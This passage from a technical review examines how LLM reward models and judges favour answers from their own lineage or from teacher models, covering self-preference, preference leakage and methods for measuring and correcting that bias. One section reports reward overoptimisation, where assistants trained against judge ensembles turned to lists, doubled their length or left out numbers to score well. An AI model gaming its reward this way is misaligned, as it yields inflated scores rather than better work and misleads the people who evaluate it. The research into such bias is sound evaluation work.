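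They also adapted the formula for a DPO model's implicit score, which compares a tuned model's probabilities with its starting model's. The same formula can describe the difference between any two models, as if one were a tuned version of the other. A plain logarithm of the probability ratio doesn't work well here, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

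score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 30% scores 0.22. A junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a much larger probability ratio but scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

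When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

A Llama model is thus more likely than a Gemma model to give the kind of answer that a Llama-based judge ranks higher. The size of this effect on scores for ordinary replies is unknown, because the judges in this study scored only single words. The 2025 study did search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns.

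### How much preference data it takes

To see whether training removes these tendencies, Christian and colleagues trained their own judges from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. They scored the full vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two judges was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended. During training, the Gemma-based judge raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based judge raised its scores for words such as "families".

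In runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the gap further. It took about 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based judges close together. A judge based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based judge, and its gap with the Llama-based judge remained at 106,000 pairs. In the run on 77,000 pairs, that gap seemed to widen.

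Another team's public judges, based on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The team had added a training term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its other tendencies.

These amounts are only rough guides. The new judges were trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. This may limit how far a judge can differ from the pretrained model it started from, and retraining all the weights might close the gap with less data. But the runs tracked only freedom and love, and judges that agree on those values may still differ in ways nobody has measured.

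### Familiar wording

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied full-length answers and asked whether judges reward the writing style of particular language models. Their measure starts with how likely model m is to write answer y to prompt x, adjusted for length:

s_m(y|x) = ln P_m(y|x) / (length of y in bytes)

This is high for any commonplace text, whoever wrote it. They therefore subtracted the median value from a panel of other models:

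Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y|x) − median of s_p(y|x) over the other models p

Suppose a 100-byte answer has a log-probability of −60 under model m and a median log-probability of −70 under the other models. Dividing by length gives −0.6 and −0.7 per byte, so Δs is 0.1. A less likely answer of the same length, with log-probabilities of −160 and −170, also has a Δs of 0.1. Δs therefore distinguishes wording that is typical of one model from wording that is typical of all of them.

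They computed it for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between Δs and the scores from each of five judges.

| Judge | Average size of correlation, ten models | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correlation with the judge's own base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
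| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | not on the panel |

The average correlation is about 0.1, and its magnitude reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in score ranks is associated with style: about 1% on average, and 4% to 16% for the models with the strongest correlations.

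The results don't show that judges favour their own base. All five judges had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not the base of any of them. The two larger Skywork judges are useful to compare because they had the same training but different bases. The Llama-based judge had a correlation of 0.19 with Llama 3.1's style, and the Qwen-based judge had 0.17. Their correlations with Qwen3 8B's style were 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. All of these differences are within the margin of error.

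Fein and colleagues suggest that judges may learn to favor certain styles from preference data in which a few model families are very common. Answer quality could also explain part of the correlation. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns relatively high probability to good answers, a judge that rewards good answers will seem to reward Qwen's style. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, so prompt offsets may have inflated or reduced the correlations.

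### Ranking answers from the same lineage

A better test for favouritism is to give the same answers to judges with different base models. Malik and colleagues did this with 977 prompts, each answered by eight language models. Every judge ranked the eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers compared the average ranks from judges based on Tülu, Llama Instruct and Qwen.

Each group of judges ranked answers from its own lineage slightly higher than the other groups did. Every judge ranked the same answers, so answer quality alone can't explain the difference. The effect was statistically significant, and it held when the researchers separated the judges by the preference data used to train them. The preference data also affected the rankings. Judges trained on the Tülu preference mix, which includes answers from Tülu's supervised model, ranked Tülu's answers higher than judges trained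 on Skywork's data did.

Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but the judges built from them ranked Tülu's answers differently. Pretraining can't explain that difference, so some of a judge's preferences come from the later fine-tuning of the model it was built from.

### Judges from one pretraining run

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of pretraining on judges' errors. The researchers pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 judges per size for each task, and judges of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs.

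The judges disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected by best-of-n. The selecting judge scored its own choices highest. Judges from other pretraining runs scored those choices significantly lower, while judges from the same pretraining run overrated them. This gap persisted in larger judges. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two judges from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one judge made the judges' rankings diverge further, and judges from different runs agreed least.

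All of this came from changing the seed while keeping the architecture and the source of the text constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that shared pretraining data may therefore have hidden some of the overoptimisation in Bai and colleagues' two-judge test.

The researchers next combined judges into ensembles of five. In one test, each ensemble chose among several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger judge compared its choices with the supervised model's ordinary summaries. Single judges achieved an average win rate of 85.3%. Ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and those that differed in pretraining seed reached 90%. (The judges' training included a centring term, because taking the median of several judges' scores makes sense only if their prompt offsets are similar.)

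The larger judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so the researchers also used a prompted PaLM 2 model as a judge. Its ratings also showed an advantage for ensembles, but they showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning than the larger judge's ratings did.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members rewarded the same bad habits, so combining their scores didn't help. When the researchers used one of these ensembles to train an assistant, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A summariser trained for factual consistency wrote less and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that, as an ensemble grows, training against it converges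 on the result of training against the judges' average reward, which still contains any bias they all share.

### Better for training, worse for measurement

A close relationship between judge and model can be an advantage in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 judges to train the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B with reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting models on nine benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 54.1. The table leaves out three judges that the researchers trained on flipped preferences to make them worse.

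| Judge's starting model | Judge's preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (nine judges) | Tülu mix, sometimes with Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (two judges) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three judges) | Tülu mix, sometimes with Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

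The Llama-based judges were the best at ranking answers and at choosing one of 16, but the worst for reinforcement learning, where one of them barely improved the model. A spoiled Tülu-based judge, which scored only 42.0 on RewardBench 2, did as well as the best Llama-based judge. The difference can't come from the training data, because the Llama-based judges learned from the same preference mix as the successful judges. The trained models were scored on benchmarks rather than by the judge used in training, so the advantage of a related judge isn't just inflated scores.

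The runs don't show why lineage matters so much. It may be because a judge copied from the model's own branch makes finer distinctions among the answers the model tends to give. That would fit Razin and colleagues' theory that training depends on how widely a judge's scores vary over the model's own answers.

These results are also weaker evidence about pretraining than the word "lineage" suggests. The Llama-based judges had the same pretrained ancestor as the model they trained, but this wasn't enough to make them useful. None of the 17 judges came from a different pretrained model, because the researchers used only judges with the same tokeniser as Tülu. Eisenstein and colleagues did train a PaLM 2 assistant with T5-based judges and reported strong results for the ensembles, so an unrelated judge can work, but they had no PaLM-based judge for comparison.

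A developer thus has a good reason to build the training judge from the model's own branch. An evaluator who then looks for a second judge may well choose another from the same family, which is a problem if the two judges share a bias. Suppose judges built on some pretrained model add 0.5 points to any answer with a certain feature that doesn't affect its quality. The table shows how much this would inflate the average score of three models.

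| Model | Answers with the feature | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, same ancestor as the judge | 40% | 0.20 |
| Tuned model, trained against a judge with the same ancestor | 80% | 0.40 |
| Model from another family | 10% | 0.05 |

If tuning had left the feature at 40%, the inflation would cancel when the evaluator compared the two variants. An inherited bias therefore distorts comparisons between variants of one base model less than comparisons between model families, as long as training doesn't change how often the favored feature appears. Training against a related judge makes the feature more common, because that judge adds the same half point for it. The tuned model's lead over the supervised one is then 0.2 points too large. A second judge built on the same pretrained model overstates the lead by the same amount, even though it wasn't used in training.

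The figures in this example are invented. Judges showed only a slight preference for models from their own lineage, and no experiment here measured how much sharing a pretrained model with the judge changes the gap between a supervised model and its reinforcement-tuned version. The T5 results do show that a shared pretrained model can bias judges, since those from the same pretraining run overrated each other's selections. A judge built on a different pretrained model is therefore safer for measurement, even when one built on the same pretrained model is better for training.

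### Errors that unrelated models share

A judge from another family may still make errors that correlate with those of the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

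Shared architectures and developers explained part of this. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there: two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. As models improve, switching to another developer may therefore provide less independence than it used to. Some of the agreement could be harmless, because accurate models would also agree on questions where the official answer is wrong.

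*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are hard to interpret as evidence of common bias. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief.

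Both studies tested models on questions with definite answers, and reward models may share errors of taste more or less often. Published information about how models are related can also miss pairs that share errors. In the leaderboard data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though they come from different companies and have no publicly stated connection.

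## When the judge's family wrote the training data, and how to tell favour from quality

If the judge or a related model wrote a supervised model's training answers, the supervised model may score well simply because it sounds like its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

Leakage is mainly a risk when comparing the base model with the supervised model, because the base model was never trained on the teacher's answers. Later variants start from the supervised model and probably keep some of its advantage.

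### Three teachers, each also a judge

Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer all of them. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave three students per starting model. They used the base versions of both because the released chat versions might already have learned from another company's model. Each teacher then judged every pair of students on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

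On AlpacaEval 2.0, two of the Mistral students got these win rates against each other:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge put its own student first. To turn this into a leakage score, write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to teacher i's student, and AVG(i, j) for the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Then

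leakage score = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

1. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% across the two judges. Its own teacher gives it 9.15 points more than that, which is 19.9% of the average.
2. Gemini's student averages 54.05%. Its own teacher also gives it 9.15 points more, which is 16.9% of the average.
3. The mean of the two percentages is 18.4%.

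Without ties, the formula reduces to d / [4a(1 − a)], where d is the difference between the two judges' win rates for one student and a is the average of those win rates. For evenly matched students the denominator is 1, so a leakage score of 18.4% means the judges' win rates differ by about 18 percentage points. The same difference gives a score nearly three times as high if one student wins only 10% of the time on average, so scores from lopsided pairs need careful interpretation.

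The table gives the scores for each pair of teachers, averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
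| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Two of the six pairs show almost no leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was not significantly different from zero with either set of students in a bootstrap over the Arena-Hard prompts. Leakage is therefore common but not inevitable when a teacher judges its own student.

The score can't show which of the two judges is more biased, because one fair judge and one very biased judge can produce the same number as two moderately biased ones. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy. It's also possible that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case neither would stand out when compared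 with the other.

The figures depend on the set-up. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5% to 4.5%. Repeating the experiment in Chinese gave an average of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. Small student models generally showed more leakage than large ones from the same family, perhaps because a small model picks up formatting more easily than substance.

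### How close the relation has to be

In the main experiment, the teacher and the judge were the same model. Li and colleagues then varied how the teacher and judge were related, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
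| Same family, neighbouring versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions | 2.8% |

For the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on text from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o and Gemini then judged. The judges' influence was almost as strong after this extra generation of training. This matters when tracing a public dataset, because the answers may come from a model that has no obvious link to the judge but was trained on the judge's text.

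The judges from neighbouring versions were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The more distant relatives were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These two are much weaker judges, and a judge that makes more random mistakes gives win rates closer to 50%, which shrinks any disagreement between judges. Some of the fall to 2.8% may therefore come from noise rather than distance.

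The leakage score rose with the teacher's share of the training data, and Li and colleagues saw no threshold below which it vanished. They varied that share from 10% to 70% by replacing some of the teacher's answers with human-written answers or with answers from many models.

### Answers leak more than labels

Supervised training on a teacher's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, while DPO gave only 5.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, arguing that learning from pairs makes a model less likely to memorise its data. But the teacher's contribution also differed. In the DPO version, the student first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then picked the better of two answers to each prompt, without writing either. Choosing between two texts passes on far less of a teacher's style than writing a whole answer does.

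The experiment therefore doesn't show that DPO is safe. Many preference datasets contain answers that the teacher wrote, and training on those might leak much more. With four of the teacher's answers in the prompt and no training, the score was −2.7%.

The first thing to check when comparing variants is where their supervised data came from. Li and colleagues tested only prompted judges, so the size of the effect for reward models is unknown. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices, like many of those Malik and colleagues used, could plausibly favour models trained on GPT-4o's outputs in the same way.

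### Style without recognition

Judges favour their own students' answers without being able to recognise them reliably. Li and colleagues showed each judge single answers and asked whether one of its students had written them. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. When given two answers and asked which came from their student, they were right 30% to 52% of the time. But a small classifier based on BERT, an early Google language model, identified the correct student out of three 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore do contain traces of their teachers, and the judges reward those traces.

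To find out which marks matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers before they were judged again. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or formatting lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the wording hardly affected it. The same model rewrote all the answers, which would make them more alike whatever the instruction, so the figures for each type of change are rough.

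Leakage was weakest on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and stronger on writing and programming. This is consistent with style causing the leakage, since style can influence a verdict more when several answers are acceptable.

Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with Arena's human votes. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Arena. The GPT-4 version used as the judge ranked one place higher. The comparison covers few models, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

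In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage by training two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges scored the results on 200 held-out scenarios. Leakage should change the gap between scores from judges of different families as a model trains on more of Claude's text. No judge met the criterion for favouring either its own family or the source of the training data. The criterion was strict because the effect of the training data had to be significant for both models. No dental expert has graded the answers, so the study can't show whether the judges were accurate.

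### Comparing judges on one candidate

A judge may also rate models from its own family highly because they are better. The leakage score avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same students. Many other studies use a simpler measure, the difference between the support a judge gives its own family and the support it gives other models. This difference grows with the family's quality as well as with the judge's bias.

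*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) works out how favour and quality get mixed up. The study used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared every pair of candidates on 194 prompts, in both orders, and no model judged its own answers. A candidate scores 1 for winning in both orders, 0 for losing in both and 0.5 if the order changes the winner. The support P(j, c) is the average score that judge family j gives candidate family c.

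Each comparison hands out one point in total, so a judge's support for the four candidates always averages 0.5. Support then splits into parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average of 0.5, and a_j is judge j's general tendency to score high or low, which must be zero in this design. The candidate effect b_c reflects how highly the four judges together rate family c's answers. The interaction γ_jc is the extra support judge j gives candidate c in particular. Both b and γ are deviations from an average, so b sums to zero over the candidates, and γ sums to zero over the candidates for each judge and over the judges for each candidate.

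The simple measure stays within one judge's row of the table. It takes the support that judge f gives its own family and subtracts the average support it gives the other three. Since the four candidate effects add up to zero, the other three average −b_f/3, and the same holds for the interactions. The result is

row comparison = (b_f + b_f/3) + (γ_ff + γ_ff/3) = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

A good family makes its judge look biased, and a poor family hides its judge's bias.

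The remedy is to keep the candidate fixed and change the judge. Subtract the average support that the other three judges give family f from the support that its own judge gives it. All four judges are looking at the same answers, so b_f appears on both sides and cancels:

column comparison = 4/3 × γ_ff

This is the same-family lift. The cells for Qwen, the strongest of the four candidates, and Yi, the weakest, show how much the choice matters.

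| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Average support that its judge gives the other three candidates | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Row comparison | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Column comparison (same-family lift) | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The Qwen judge looks badly biased and the Yi judge fair in the row comparison, but they look equally biased in the column comparison. Qwen's higher quality raises its row figure by 0.084, while Yi's lower quality reduces its figure by 0.080. Across the four families, the row figures correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' strength.

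All four lifts were positive and significant: 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The overall lift was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). For comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was about 1.1 points in May 2026, although its win rates are a different quantity. The lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 versions of the analysis, and fell to 3.7 without the Qwen judge.

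All the candidates were finished chat models, so subtracting 6.7 points from the gap between a base model and its tuned version is not justified. A judge may favour each stage of its own family by a different amount.

### Is the extra support deserved?

The column comparison controls for quality that all the judges detect, but not for quality that only a related judge detects. A Qwen judge might interpret Qwen's reasoning more accurately than the other judges do, in which case its higher score would be justified.

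Awuni and colleagues tested this with human labels. Two annotators who didn't know which models had written the answers agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. In a regression predicting support, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it. The human verdict also predicted support, but it didn't explain the family effect. This makes it less likely that judges favoured their own family's answers because those answers were better. It doesn't rule this out, because the annotators often disagreed and both could have missed small differences in quality.

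Familiarity is another possible explanation. Judges assigned higher probabilities to answers from their own family, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families (typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%). When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The same-family advantage in odds fell from 35% to 12% but remained significant.

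The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because adding a variable can change a coefficient even when that variable is not a cause. Something else, such as similar training data, could make related answers both easier to predict and more appealing. The familiarity measure also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

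The lift may be an underestimate. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and these reversed pairs count as ties, which hide any favouritism in them. Among pairs with a consistent winner the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs aren't a fair sample. If a judge had a steady preference and picked the preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts would conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself 78.8% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on position.

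### Human scores as a yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with quality by putting human scores into the equation. Their judges grade one answer at a time, and the model for a grade is, in simplified form,

judge's grade = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's family)

Leniency and β vary by judge, to account for judges that score everyone generously or use only the top of the scale. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. Two answers with a human score of 0.5 should both get 0.40, but if the judge wrote one of them, it gives that one 0.65. λ applies to answers by other members of the judge's family, so it measures family bias separately from self-preference.

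The data consisted of answers from nine models to 596 prompts, graded by three trained people and by the same nine models. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness to a supplied text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. (Llama judges had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' data too, and favoured their student models least in Li and colleagues' experiment.) Many of the biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most grades fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but a shift of that size can still reverse the order of two leading models.

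The method depends on how good the human scores are. If they are a noisy measure of quality, the regression adjusts for quality too little, so a strong model will seem to favour its own answers when it judges, and a weak model will seem to underrate its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B roughly fit this pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, and the main results held when grades from unrelated language models replaced the human scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also have to assume that, self-preference aside, judges have the same tastes as people. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count its taste for length as self-preference.

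### Outside judges as a yardstick

Human scores are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a majority vote of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the gold judgment. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's own answer and its rival's, on the Bradley–Terry scale, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own answer. Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the gold win rate:

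DBG = average over prompts of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But the gold win rate was 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama underrated Qwen by 4.5. With only two judges, both of them interested parties, there would be no way to tell. (With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither figure is precise.)

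The DBG score still depends partly on answer quality. A bias of 0.4 adds 9.9 points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, but only 1.5 points when δ is 3, because the judge's own answer would nearly always win anyway. The gold judgments are also fallible. On 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

Small models had by far the highest self-preference scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7% and the 14B version 2.1%, both against the same Llama model. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6% and the tuned version 0.2%, so tuning doesn't necessarily make self-preference worse.

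Poor judgment alone could produce these large scores. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer about 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is about 42%, even though it has no preference for itself.

In the same study, Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on one public chat dataset. When judging their own and each other's answers, the two models then had DBG scores of 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' chat versions. Training on the same text seems to make two models' answers and preferences more alike, so that each favours its own answers less.

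### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, factual questions and programming, answers can be checked for correctness, so no person or outside judge needs to set the standard. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. To separate deserved from undeserved self-preference, they looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

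For strong models, most self-preference was deserved. When choosing their own answers on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 95.2%. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Most of a strong model's self-preference can still be deserved, because its answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose the model is right on 96 of 100 problems where only one of the two answers is right, and always chooses its own answer when it is right. It then chooses its own answer correctly 96 times and, at 86%, incorrectly about 3.4 times, so 97% of its self-preference is deserved. Looking only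 at the problems it got wrong would give a very different impression of the same judge.

### Own mistakes and other models' mistakes

A judge that gets a problem wrong may miss the same error in any model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, and asked the judge again. Only the extra favour the judge shows its own answer, compared with the substitute, counts as self-preference.

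They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining bias was zero or negative. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
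|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answers half the time and chose other models' worse answers just as often, so its high DBG score probably reflects guessing. The largest Qwen model did prefer its own errors, though the MATH-500 figure comes from only 20 problems. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written it than when another model had.

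The control's weakness is that it only requires the replacement and the original answer to have lost to the same opponent, so the replacement may be better or worse than the original. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer, and when they used only models of similar ability.

An evaluator has less reason to be reassured than a researcher studying whether models recognise themselves, because the control treats a judge's blind spots as ordinary error. Models from the judge's family often share those blind spots and still get inflated scores as a result.

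The control also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason in writing before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges who did so chose their own wrong answers less often. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

Judges show little favouritism when they can see the correct answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about a text and then had judges compare the replies with the correct answer. They counted a case as self-preference if a model accepted its own reply and all six other judges rejected it. Among replies that didn't match the correct answer word for word, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in under 1% for Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen 2 models. Judges favoured replies from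 other models in their own family even less. The 5.8% may reflect that the small Llama judge is too lenient with every model, because the measure doesn't subtract how often it alone accepted other models' replies.

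## Correcting the bias and designing a sound comparison

An evaluator who knows that a judge overrates certain models can adjust its scores, change the judge, add other judges, or have people check a sample of its verdicts. Researchers have tried all of these, but almost always on finished chat models, so there is little evidence of how well they work when a comparison includes a base model.

### Matching scores to human votes

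The most direct correction lowers an overrated model's scores until they fit human votes. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) first used five reward models to score many language models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions. They then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating on Arena, which is based on human votes. Scores and ratings correlated strongly, but some language models scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B tuned with a method related to DPO.

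The overrated models had all been through preference optimisation, so in a comparison of variants this bias would favour the later stages of training.

To measure the bias for a pair of models, Zhu and colleagues convert the Elo ratings into an expected win rate P and compare it with P̂, the win rate that the reward model's scores predict:

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

GPT-4o-mini had a rating of 1272 and the Gemma model 1216, so Gemma should win 42% of the time. With a Skywork reward model as judge, the mismatch was 0.639, which implies that Gemma won about 79% of the time.

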